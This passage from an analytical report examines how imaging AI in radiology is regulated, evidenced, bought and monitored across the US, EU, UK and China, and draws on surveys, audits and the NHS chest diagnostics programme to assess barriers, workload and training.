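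The rules for claims against radiologists have not changed. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement, and withdrew it that October. *Augmenting, Not Replacing* calls the lack of such a directive a major shortcoming, because fault is left to be decided under national laws that may differ considerably. In the paper's Italian survey, 51% of respondents chose more than one party when asked who should be responsible if AI led to litigation, and the most popular combinations included the software company.

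Chinese law already had a rule for defective devices when radiologists in the first national survey complained about missing legal guidelines. Under the Tort Liability Law of 2010, and now under the Civil Code, a patient injured by a defective medical device can claim from the manufacturer or from the hospital, which can then recover the money from the manufacturer. If a doctor was careless, the hospital pays. The complaint may still have been fair, because neither law specifies when a program that misses a tumour counts as defective, and a general rule is little help to a radiologist deciding whether to follow an alert.

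### Permission to sell

To get clearance in the United States, a company has to show the FDA that its program is as safe and effective as a similar product already on the market. If no similar product exists, the company can ask the FDA to create a new device class, and later products can use the company's product for comparison.

The evidence that federal regulations require depends on the software's task. Companies must show in tests that software for marking suspicious areas improves readers' performance in the intended patients, and that triage software triages effectively. Neither regulation requires a trial that follows patients, like MASAI, which counted interval cancers. Clearance is therefore evidence that the software helped in a test, but weak evidence that patients at a particular hospital will do better.

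The FDA can regulate AI tools only if they are medical devices. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) warns that many tools fall outside the FDA's authority, including some that support clinical decisions. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but not software that analyses medical images, so imaging AI is among the more closely regulated kinds of medical AI. It is less clear whether the FDA can regulate a general chatbot when a doctor uploads a photo of a rash to it, since its maker may never have offered it for diagnosis.

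In the EU, imaging AI needs a CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that the product meets European law. Under the Medical Devices Regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis usually also needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices and manufacturers. Under the older rules, companies could place some imaging software in the lowest risk class and certify it themselves. Products from that time can stay on sale during a transition period, so two programs with the same mark may have gone through very different checks.

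China places software that helps doctors identify or assess lesions in its highest risk class if experience with the algorithm is still limited. Such software needs approval from the national regulator, whereas programs that only process or measure images usually fall into the middle class. The regulator's review centre published its first guidance on deep-learning software for clinical decisions in July 2019, probably shortly after the first national survey was carried out. Fuller guidance, published in March 2022, covers the collection and labelling of data, the training and testing of the algorithm, and later updates. The guidance is not strictly binding, but companies that use other methods must justify them.

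The Chinese clinicians complained that standards were missing, and these documents largely provide them for market approval. They are written for manufacturers and reviewers, so they are of little help to a department that wants to test a product on its own scanners.

### The EU AI Act's later date

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a second set of duties for many medical devices. According to the law firm Osborne Clarke, one condition for high-risk status is that the product needs a third-party assessment before it goes on sale. Most imaging AI meets this condition because it needs a notified body's certificate. Manufacturers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check the quality of training data, keep technical records and design the product so people can oversee it. Hospitals must follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent staff and monitor how the system performs.

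None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. In June 2026, the European Parliament voted 423 to 57, with 174 abstentions, to postpone them. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the new date for AI in products already covered by EU safety law as 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. The change became law in July as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

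The regulation's preamble gives the late preparation of technical standards as one reason for the postponement. This partly supports clinicians who say that standards are missing, although these standards would cover how manufacturers comply with the act, not which nodule detector a radiologist should buy.

The regulation also weakens a duty to train staff. Organisations that use AI previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about it, but now only have to take measures to support this. Training was already limited. In *Augmenting, Not Replacing*, 38% of respondents had attended a course on medical AI, and their hospitals had organised fewer than half of these courses. About half said they were unfamiliar with the AI Act.

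Machinery makers got a larger concession, since they now only have to comply with the safety law for their own products. Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) notes that medical devices did not get this concession. The trade association MedTech Europe says that Parliament wanted to incorporate the AI requirements into device law, but that the Council, which represents national governments, insisted on keeping both sets of rules.

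The AI Act's high-risk requirements may never apply to most imaging AI. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a reform of device law that would move medical devices to a part of the act where those requirements do not apply unless the Commission adopts a further measure, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation*. Parliament's public health committee adopted its position in early December 2026, largely retaining the Commission's proposal, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the final text.

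Manufacturers argue that the overlap between the AI Act and medical device law adds work without making devices safer. The TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warns that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Both sides have a financial interest, because manufacturers pay for the assessments that testing organisations sell. An exemption would probably affect hospitals mainly by removing the act's duties for organisations that use AI, since device law deals mostly with manufacturers.

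Planning is difficult because a radiology department that signs a five-year contract today does not know whether the AI Act's monitoring duties will apply in the contract's last few years.

### Published evidence for European products

A product can have a CE mark even if no one has published a study of it. *Artificial intelligence in radiology: 100 commercially available products and their scientific evidence* (van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2021) found no peer-reviewed papers on 64 of the 100 CE-marked programs it covered. Antonissen and colleagues (2025) repeated the search for 173 products.

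| | First audit (2020 data) | Second audit (2023 data) |
|---|---|---|
| CE-marked products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers found | 237 | 639 |
| Papers on diagnostic accuracy | 65% | 57% |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers with a prospective design | 19% | 16% |
| Papers with data from several centres | 30% | 41% |

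"Evidence beyond accuracy" means studies of whether the software affects clinicians' decisions, patients' health or costs. Researchers plan a prospective study before they collect its data, which makes it harder for them to choose convenient cases.

Between 2020 and 2023, the share of products with published evidence rose a great deal, but the number without any fell only from 64 to about 59. A product without published evidence may still be good and may have been tested, because notified bodies also see unpublished data, but hospitals cannot easily check that data.

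The number of independent papers, meaning those without vendor funding or authors, rose from 116 to nearly 290. Their share of all papers fell slightly, but that could be due to chance. Companies were involved in more than half of the papers. Their involvement doesn't make a study wrong, but a company can choose which hospitals take part and may be slow to publish a disappointing result.

Clinicians therefore had good reason to doubt product credibility in 2019, and they have less reason today. But in 2023 about two-thirds of products still lacked evidence that they change decisions, outcomes or costs. The audits also covered only whether evidence exists, so a product counts as having evidence even if its one paper found that it performed poorly.

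The second audit is out of date because its search ended in March 2023, before the MASAI and PRAIM results were published. Even those results do not show how well rival mammography software performs, since it may miss different cancers.

### Choosing and monitoring a product

Because approval and published studies leave many questions unanswered, hospitals have to do some of their own testing. In January 2024, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand published a joint statement on developing, buying, implementing and monitoring AI tools. It sets out what buyers should consider before introducing a product and suggests ways to check that the product remains safe and stable afterwards.

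The American College of Radiology, one of the five, also runs ARCH-AI, a recognition programme for hospitals and practices. Participating sites need a group that oversees AI, a list of the algorithms in use, a process for choosing products, staff training and regular monitoring. They also take part in Assess-AI, a registry that compares the software's output with radiologists' reports and lets sites compare their results with other sites' results.

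Such a registry can help because one hospital often has too few cases to notice a decline. Suppose a hospital sees 100 patients with pulmonary embolism a year and its software normally finds 90% of the clots. The margin of error for one year's figure is about 6 percentage points, so the hospital could easily mistake a real drop to 85% for chance variation. With 5,000 cases from 50 hospitals, the margin is less than 1 point, although a problem at a single site could be missed in the average.

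The registry's method can also count errors as successes. If the software misses a clot and the radiologist follows its output, the output and the report agree. Automation bias could therefore make a product seem better the more radiologists rely on it. To find these errors, a hospital would have to compare the output with later diagnoses, or have a second radiologist read a sample of scans without AI.

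| Guidance or rule | What it asks of hospitals | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Joint statement of five societies (2024) | Evaluate products before purchase and monitor them afterwards | None |
| ARCH-AI and Assess-AI | Oversight group, list of algorithms, training, monitoring, sharing of data | Voluntary programme |
| Royal College of Radiologists' guidance on AI deployment (2024) | Plan the introduction of AI, involve the right staff and monitor results | None |
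| NHS clinical safety standard DCB0160 | Appoint a clinical safety officer, record hazards and make a safety case | Mandatory for the NHS in England |
| EU AI Act | Follow instructions, assign competent oversight and monitor performance | Binding from August 2028, unless the reform exempts devices |

The English safety standard is the only one in the table that hospitals must already follow, and it applies to health software in general. A hospital could meet it by listing "the software misses a fracture" as a hazard and requiring a radiologist to read every scan. The hospital would not have to measure how many fractures the software misses.

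Voluntary guidance can matter in court. The American College of Radiology publishes practice parameters that describe good practice for particular types of imaging, and states in them that they are not inflexible rules and should not serve as a legal standard of care. Even so, a patient's lawyer may point to published advice on monitoring and ask why the hospital ignored it. A hospital that followed the advice would have a better defence, though no court seems to have tested this for imaging AI.

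Guidance for US hospitals is still growing. *AMA issues AI guidance for health systems*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes an American Medical Association toolkit with eight steps for introducing and managing AI, including rules on permitted uses and staff training. In June 2026, the association also resolved to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evaluating and validating AI that supports clinical decisions. This suggests that it considers the existing standards insufficient.

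Neither hospitals nor device makers are eager to pay for monitoring AI devices. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to do it, partly because flaws in opaque systems are hard to identify from outside. AdvaMed, which represents US device makers, has urged the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's actual risk. The FDA is considering whether AI devices need a new regulatory framework. Until it decides, much of the monitoring is left to hospitals, and few may be doing it thoroughly, judging by the 2022 European survey.

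A head of department can now find several documents on how to buy and monitor imaging AI, so "missing standards" no longer describes the situation well. However, none of these documents sets a minimum level of performance, such as the lowest acceptable sensitivity for a program that looks for brain bleeds.

### Guidelines for colonoscopy

*Provider Attitudes and Perceptions on Using Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Soleymanjahi, Rajashekar and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 13 surveys with 1,538 respondents, mostly specialists in digestive diseases and trainees. In two British surveys, 92% and 51% of respondents named the lack of guidelines as a concern. Two sets of guidelines on software that detects polyps followed in 2025, one from the American Gastroenterological Association and one from an international panel convened by the medical journal *BMJ*.

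The complaints apparently had some influence on the guidelines. Soleymanjahi and colleagues write that their findings helped direct the guidelines' development, and four of the researchers also worked on one of the two guidelines.

However, neither guideline recommended using the software. The American association made no recommendation for or against it because the evidence was too uncertain, and the *BMJ* panel weakly recommended against routine use. Doctors who said they were waiting for guidelines may have expected encouragement. A guideline can settle their doubts and still reduce adoption, so the lack of one does not always hold back doctors who would otherwise use the software.

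It is unknown whether the guidelines changed opinion. All the surveys in the review date from 2018 to 2023, before either guideline came out, and no later survey seems to have repeated the British questions. The two British surveys, with 104 and 75 respondents, took place within about six months of each other, but their results differ by 41 percentage points. Chance cannot explain such a gap, so the questions or the respondents must have differed. To measure a change in opinion, a repeat survey would need the same wording and similar respondents.

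Concern about accountability for misdiagnosis varied even more, from 12% of respondents in one survey to 85% in another. The two British surveys reported 85% and 19%, and Soleymanjahi and colleagues suggest that familiarity with AI may explain part of the difference. In the first, 28% of respondents had formal training in AI, and in the second, 77% were familiar with it. Training and familiarity are different measures, so these figures only weakly support the explanation.

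Two small American studies surveyed doctors before and after they used polyp-detection software. In one, 88% were enthusiastic beforehand and 90% were after taking part in a trial, although the software had not increased adenoma detection in that trial. Only 36% believed that AI could improve detection, so the doctors apparently liked the software for other reasons, such as the reassurance of a second check.

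In the other study, complaints became more common with use. The share of doctors who found the software too distracting, or expected to, rose from 25% to 59%, and the share concerned about false alarms rose from 69% to 82%. Even so, 65% of the doctors who had used it saw a strong role for AI in colonoscopy once developers had refined it. Only 16 doctors answered the first questionnaire and 17 the second, which was limited to those who had chosen to switch the software on.

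## What departments report after introducing AI

Hospitals are adopting imaging AI without binding rules on how to choose and monitor it. Most radiology departments in the United Kingdom now use it, as do most neuroradiology departments in a US survey. Their experience suggests that some barriers that clinicians cite in surveys rarely prevent a purchase, and that installing and checking the software takes more staff time than many buyers expect.

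### The UK census

The Royal College of Radiologists, the UK's professional body for radiologists, surveys the clinical directors of the country's radiology departments every year. All of them answered the *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, for which data collection began in September 2025, so it has no non-response bias. The college's June 2026 announcement of the results, *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*, reports that 75% of departments use AI, up from 69% in 2024.

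The college also asked how each type of AI had affected the workload. The last three columns cover only departments that use AI for the task, and some rows add up to 101% because of rounding.

| Task | Departments using AI for it | Less work | No change | More work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding features on scans | 58% | 13% | 73% | 15% |
| Acquiring images | 41% | 16% | 52% | 32% |
| Prioritising scans | 26% | 23% | 70% | 8% |
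| Planning staff rotas | 13% | 15% | 60% | 25% |
| Managing referrals and appointments | 12% | 6% | 83% | 11% |
| Drafting reports | 11% | 24% | 76% | 0% |

The college emphasises report drafting, which had the highest share of directors reporting less work, at 24%. That is only about four directors, because the census implies that roughly 17 of the UK's 160 or so departments use AI to draft reports. If one of the four had answered differently, the figure would have been 18%. The share was almost as high for software that prioritises scans, which more than twice as many departments use.

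The college concludes from these results that the NHS should focus on AI for administrative tasks. The table supports this only for drafting software, which no director said had created extra work. For rotas and referrals, which are also administrative, more directors reported extra work than less work. Participants in a roundtable had reached much the same conclusion as the college before the census, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI Deployment in the NHS* (2025).

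The directors answered for the previous 12 months, so some were judging software their staff had only just started using, and later results may be better. On a separate question about productivity, 28% of directors whose departments had introduced AI said it had helped, and 61% saw no effect. Of those who had hired administrative support or spread work across more types of staff, 70% said this had helped.

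### Buying despite the barriers

US neuroradiologists, who specialise in images of the brain and spine, also report wide use of AI but modest benefits. *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026), a national survey, found that 81% of departments used AI, mainly for stroke. Fewer used it to generate reports, outline structures or improve image quality. Respondents saw little effect on workload, found performance variable and worried about false positives, but most expected to use more AI within five years.

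The main barriers in this survey were cost, difficulty with integration and limited evidence that the products work. Four out of five departments still used at least one program, though this figure counts a department with a single stroke program the same as one with twenty programs. The barriers may have stopped the remaining departments from using AI, or kept many departments from adding more programs after the first.

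An older series from the Netherlands followed use and barriers over time. Van Leeuwen, de Rooij and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical use of artificial intelligence products for radiology in the Netherlands*, counted 14 departments using AI in 2020 and 23 in 2022, although the number of departments that replied fell from 43 to 33. The number of programs in use across these departments rose from 19 to 68. Yet cost and IT problems remained the major obstacles, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Which radiology AI tools are the Dutch using clinically?*

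People may name cost and integration as barriers more often after buying AI, because they now know the price and have tried to connect the software. A high percentage of respondents naming these barriers is therefore weak evidence that a department will refuse to buy.

Money still seems to affect which hospitals get AI. Iversen (2026), in *Hospital resources, not patient factors, drive stroke AI adoption*, reports on 2,116 Medicare stroke episodes at 1,076 US hospitals between 2020 and 2023. Use of software that detects blocked brain arteries depended largely on a hospital's resources and infrastructure rather than on its patients. The study identified use from bills for a special Medicare payment, so it would have missed hospitals that used the software without billing for it. Well-resourced hospitals may also be better at billing, which would exaggerate the pattern.

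Managers seem to worry more about money and IT than about law. In a 2025 poll of 93 US hospital imaging administrators by the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM, 2026), cost was the leading barrier, at 29%. When the market researcher Black Book asked imaging leaders what kept them from expanding AI beyond pilots, 47% named integration, 41% a shortage of IT resources, 35% price and only 19% regulatory or legal concerns. By comparison, 44% of European respondents chose legal issues. The surveys offered different lists of options, which may explain some of the gap, but managers may also have less reason to fear a lawsuit than the radiologist who signs the report.

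### Delays in the NHS programme

In 2023, NHS England set up the AI Diagnostic Fund, which spent £21 million on AI for chest X-rays and chest CT in 66 hospital trusts, the organisations that run NHS hospitals. The trusts had central funding and did not have to decide alone whether to adopt AI, which made this a useful test of the barriers. To find out how the work went, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues conducted 51 interviews and observed 57 meetings and other activities (*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, 2025).

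| Milestone | Plan | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts signed | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 in the three regions studied most closely |
| First use with patients | December 2023 | Spring 2024 |
| Use across the 66 trusts | From December 2023 | 24 trusts by November 2024, 43 by June 2025 |

Eighteen months after the planned start, about a third of the trusts were still not using the software. Regional imaging networks, each covering several trusts, ran the procurement and received between four and nine bids apiece. Across the ten networks studied, 16 suppliers bid and only two won contracts. Every network then dealt with queries from losing suppliers, some of whom alleged bias or brought legal challenges. One radiologist said choosing a product had been quick and these disputes had taken the longest.

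The networks could choose a product but had no authority to sign contracts for their trusts. In some regions, one trust signed a contract for the others to adopt, while elsewhere each trust signed its own. Trusts also had their own forms and committees for approving data protection and patient safety, and many would not accept documents in another trust's format. Some committees met infrequently, so completed forms could sit until the next meeting.

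Connecting the software to the hospitals' computers also caused delays. Where trusts used different image archives, staff and suppliers had to repeat much of the work at each trust. One network avoided this because its trusts already shared an archive. Another used the programme to introduce a shared archive, which delayed the installation but may make the next AI product easier to install.

Radiologists had warned about some of these problems. In June 2023, the month NHS England announced the fund, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Overcoming Barriers to AI Implementation in Imaging* (2023) called for a single national framework for information governance and for expert teams to help trusts install AI. *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026) later recommended simpler approvals and suggested considering national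 procurement. The evaluation may understate the difficulties, since one network was struggling so much with implementation that it declined to take part.

NHS England's own account of the results is much more positive. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article written by the consultancy KPMG, reports that AI has supported the review of 3.2 million chest X-rays and that the turnaround time for abnormal cases has fallen from about eight days to four. Four days could matter a great deal to a patient with lung cancer. But some networks had also reorganised their reporting or introduced standard codes, and Ramsay and colleagues found that such changes were affecting backlogs and turnaround times before any AI was in use. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the software.

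*Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* describes a second phase of the evaluation, which will examine costs and the experiences of staff and patients. Until the results of that phase appear, it is unclear how much of the faster turnaround is due to AI.

### Who does the work

Clinicians in the first Chinese survey ranked "workforce requirements" last among the five problems, but the NHS programme suggests that they ranked it too low. Most of them had never used an AI product, so they could easily have overlooked the work of installing one. The table lists who did this work in the NHS.

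| Step | People involved | What made it slow |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting a product | Radiologists, radiographers, chest doctors, IT and procurement staff | Long technical bids, meetings that everyone could attend, disputes with suppliers |
| Integrating it | Managers of the image archive, IT staff, the supplier | Different systems in each trust |
| Testing and approving it | Clinical leads, safety officers, data protection staff | Separate forms and committees, trial runs on old scans |
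| Training and explaining | The supplier and "super users", clinicians who train their colleagues | Little time away from reporting |
| Monitoring results | Data analysts, project managers, radiologists | Data spread across several systems |

The evaluation's timeline is in months, so the hours have to be estimated. If ten people each spent three hours on each of seven bids, they would need 210 hours, or nearly six weeks of one person's full-time work, before meeting to compare scores. Five trusts doing this separately would need more than 1,000 hours. Some networks reduced the work by having panel members score only the parts in their own field.

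Testing often included a "shadow" period, in which the software analysed current scans but nobody used its results in patients' care. This meant staff could find technical faults without putting patients at risk. They also had to set the threshold for flagging a finding. A low threshold sends more patients for CT scans, which staff have to perform and read.

Trusts with a dedicated project manager found the work much easier. Elsewhere, clinicians arranged meetings and chased approvals on top of their usual duties. This is a serious problem because the college estimates that the UK has 32% fewer consultant radiologists than it needs. In 2025, 38% of UK radiology departments had a recruitment freeze, so many could not simply hire someone to manage an AI project.

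Monitoring continues for as long as the software is in use. Cases in which the radiologist and the AI disagree would be especially informative, but Ramsay and colleagues write that hospitals find it hard to record them during normal work. Trusts probably also have no record of the scans that the software failed to analyse, and may have to ask the supplier. Seven networks struggled to provide the required figures on their services from before AI was introduced, which hospitals need in order to tell whether anything has improved.

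Several networks planned to inform patients about the software through posters, leaflets or media coverage, one considered telling patients directly, and two had no plans to inform them. Some staff compared AI to a new scanner, which hospitals don't usually announce to each patient.

### The vendors' view

Companies that sell imaging AI mostly blame conditions in hospitals for disappointing results. Stogiannos, Skelton and colleagues surveyed employees of these companies for *Vendors’ perspectives on AI implementation in medical imaging and oncology* (2025) and received 83 valid responses. When asked what kept them from meeting customers' expectations, 64% named digital infrastructure, 55% a lack of engagement from clinical settings and 42% a lack of money. Only 16% named poor algorithm performance.

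Vendors have an interest in blaming infrastructure, and US neuroradiology departments do complain about accuracy. But the independent NHS evaluation supports much of what vendors say about infrastructure. GE HealthCare, which sells scanners and AI, attributes slow progress in the NHS to repeated local approvals, complex procurement and fragmented governance, and the evaluators found the same problems.

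The complaint about engagement is less convincing, because a radiologist who misses a supplier's training session may have too many scans to report. NHS staff, in turn, complained that suppliers sent them too much paperwork and that the diagrams in the bids did not match the hospital's computer systems. Several panel members felt unable to tell the products apart, and the evaluators suggest that demonstrations on local systems could help.

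Vendors found testing outside the company the hardest stage of a product's life (60%), followed by monitoring after sale (40%). Hospitals generally want vendors to do the monitoring, so it could easily go undone. Both would benefit from agreeing before the sale on who will do it and who will pay.

### Workload and burnout

AI that looks for disease rarely saves radiologists time because they still have to read the scan. In the NHS chest programme, staff had to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's. Mock jurors were more lenient towards radiologists who worked this way, but it means the software can only add to the time each scan takes. If checking its output takes 10 seconds, a radiologist who reads 100 chest X-rays spends about 17 extra minutes.

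False alarms add to reporting time. One radiologist told the Royal College of Radiologists that AI slows down stroke reporting because radiologists have to check its findings, often decide they are wrong, and then explain this in the report. Triage software only changes the order in which images are read, which may be why NHS England reports faster results for abnormal X-rays while most directors see no change in workload.

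Radiotherapy departments have had a better experience. In the UK, 81% of cancer centres use AI to help plan treatment, and 76% of those say it reduces their workload. The software outlines tumours and organs on the images, which someone would otherwise have to do by hand, and an oncologist checks the outlines. Software that drafts reports can also save time by replacing dictation or typing. Imaging Technology News reports a claim that Rad AI's product, which writes a report's conclusion from the radiologist's dictation, saves about an hour per nine-hour shift. The claim is plausible but comes from the vendor's side.

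AI that shortens examinations can increase radiologists' work because it lets a department scan more patients. The college suggests this as one reason why 32% of directors reported a higher workload from image acquisition tools. Patients benefit from shorter waits, so extra work does not always mean the software has failed.

An analysis of nearly 400,000 imaging studies at 20 centres in a Swiss network found measurable efficiency gains but also persistent problems with integration, according to Antonopoulos, writing for the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). The researcher who presented the findings heads research and development at the network, so an independent analysis would be more convincing.

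Growing demand can also hide small savings. UK demand for complex imaging rose by 9% between 2024 and 2025, while the radiology workforce grew by 4.3%. Each radiologist therefore had about 4.5% more complex scans, so AI that saved 4% of their time would still have left them slightly busier. In the United States, Radiology Business' *Most organizations using AI for radiology are unsure of its ROI* reports that most organisations use AI to keep up with rising volumes rather than to reduce staff.

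These results make it less surprising that AI has not obviously relieved burnout. In Liu and colleagues' 2023 survey of Chinese radiologists, 40.9% of regular AI users had burnout, compared with 38.6% of those who did not use AI regularly. After statistical adjustment, regular users had 1.2 times the odds of burnout, and the odds rose with more frequent use. The link was stronger among radiologists who had heavy workloads or were less accepting of AI.

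AI may have caused some of this burnout by giving busy radiologists one more thing to check. But the busiest hospitals may also be the most likely to buy AI, and the adjustment may not have accounted for every difference in workload. The unadjusted gap is only 2.3 percentage points, or about one additional case of burnout for every 43 users. The survey is therefore better evidence against a large benefit for burnout than for serious harm.

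Burnout was still the most common complaint in a 2025 survey of 708 radiologists from 50 countries, according to HealthExec's *Despite AI, burnout continues to dog radiologists* (2025). However, 57% of respondents did not use AI routinely, so the result provides little evidence about how AI affects those who do. Everlight Radiology, which organised the survey, sells scan reporting to overstretched hospitals and so has a commercial reason to draw attention to burnout.

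### Directors and their staff

In the UK, as in China, a department may use AI even though most of its radiologists do not. In the Everlight survey, NHS employees were well aware of AI in their workplaces, but most did not use it routinely.

Directors may also judge the software differently because they often chose it. In SIIM's poll, 79% of administrators said imaging directors were the main champions of AI purchases. A director who has argued for a product may be reluctant to call it a failure. The UK directors' lukewarm answers suggest that this bias is not overwhelming. Directors also see drawbacks that their staff don't, such as months of meetings about a contract.

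Staff who use a product every day can be very critical of it. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* reports a survey of 65 radiologists about software for detecting brain bleeds. Only 12 considered its false alarm rate acceptable, and 21 agreed that it correctly identifies most bleeds. Half trusted it when it agreed with them, but just two trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. If radiologists trust the software only when it agrees with them, it is unlikely to prevent many missed bleeds. These views concern one tool, and the radiologists may remember its false alarms better than its successes.

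Members of the same department can disagree too. At one NHS site, radiographers who write reports were happy with new codes for prioritising X-rays, but radiologists disliked the wording and told the radiographers to stop using them. Some senior clinicians in the programme also asked who would be accountable if the AI missed a disease, and did not get an answer in the training. The purchase went ahead anyway, so a department can adopt AI while its staff still have the concerns they describe in surveys.

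### Training

Professional societies have responded to the lack of knowledge with new courses and teaching plans. In October 2025, SIIM announced a recommended syllabus it wrote with the RSNA, the American College of Radiology and the American Association of Physicists in Medicine. The syllabus covers people who use AI, people who buy it, clinicians who advise developers, and developers. Separating these groups is sensible because a radiologist who checks marks on a scan needs different skills from a manager who compares bids.

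The RSNA followed in September 2026 with a certificate for radiologists. Imaging Technology News' *AI Certificate Program Being Offered by RSNA* (2026) describes six on-demand modules on evaluating, introducing and using imaging AI, with cases and practical exercises. The self-paced format helps radiologists who cannot leave work for a course, but they still need time to study. One NHS radiographer knew that online training for the new software existed but had not yet found time to look for it, and asked for protected hours.

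Radiographers need training as well. Giusti, Zanobini and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, surveyed 222 Italian radiographers and found that 41% felt unprepared or fairly unprepared to use AI at work. Respondents could pick up to three training topics, and most often picked usage protocols (38%) and professional responsibility (37%). They make up less than 1% of Italy's radiographers, so the percentages are uncertain.

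General courses cover concepts such as false positives, but each hospital has to write its own protocol for what a radiographer should do when the AI flags a collapsed lung at night and no radiologist is in the building. Some NHS staff still lacked confidence after their training and wanted more demonstrations and practice cases. A hospital could provide these using its own old scans, including some that the software got wrong.
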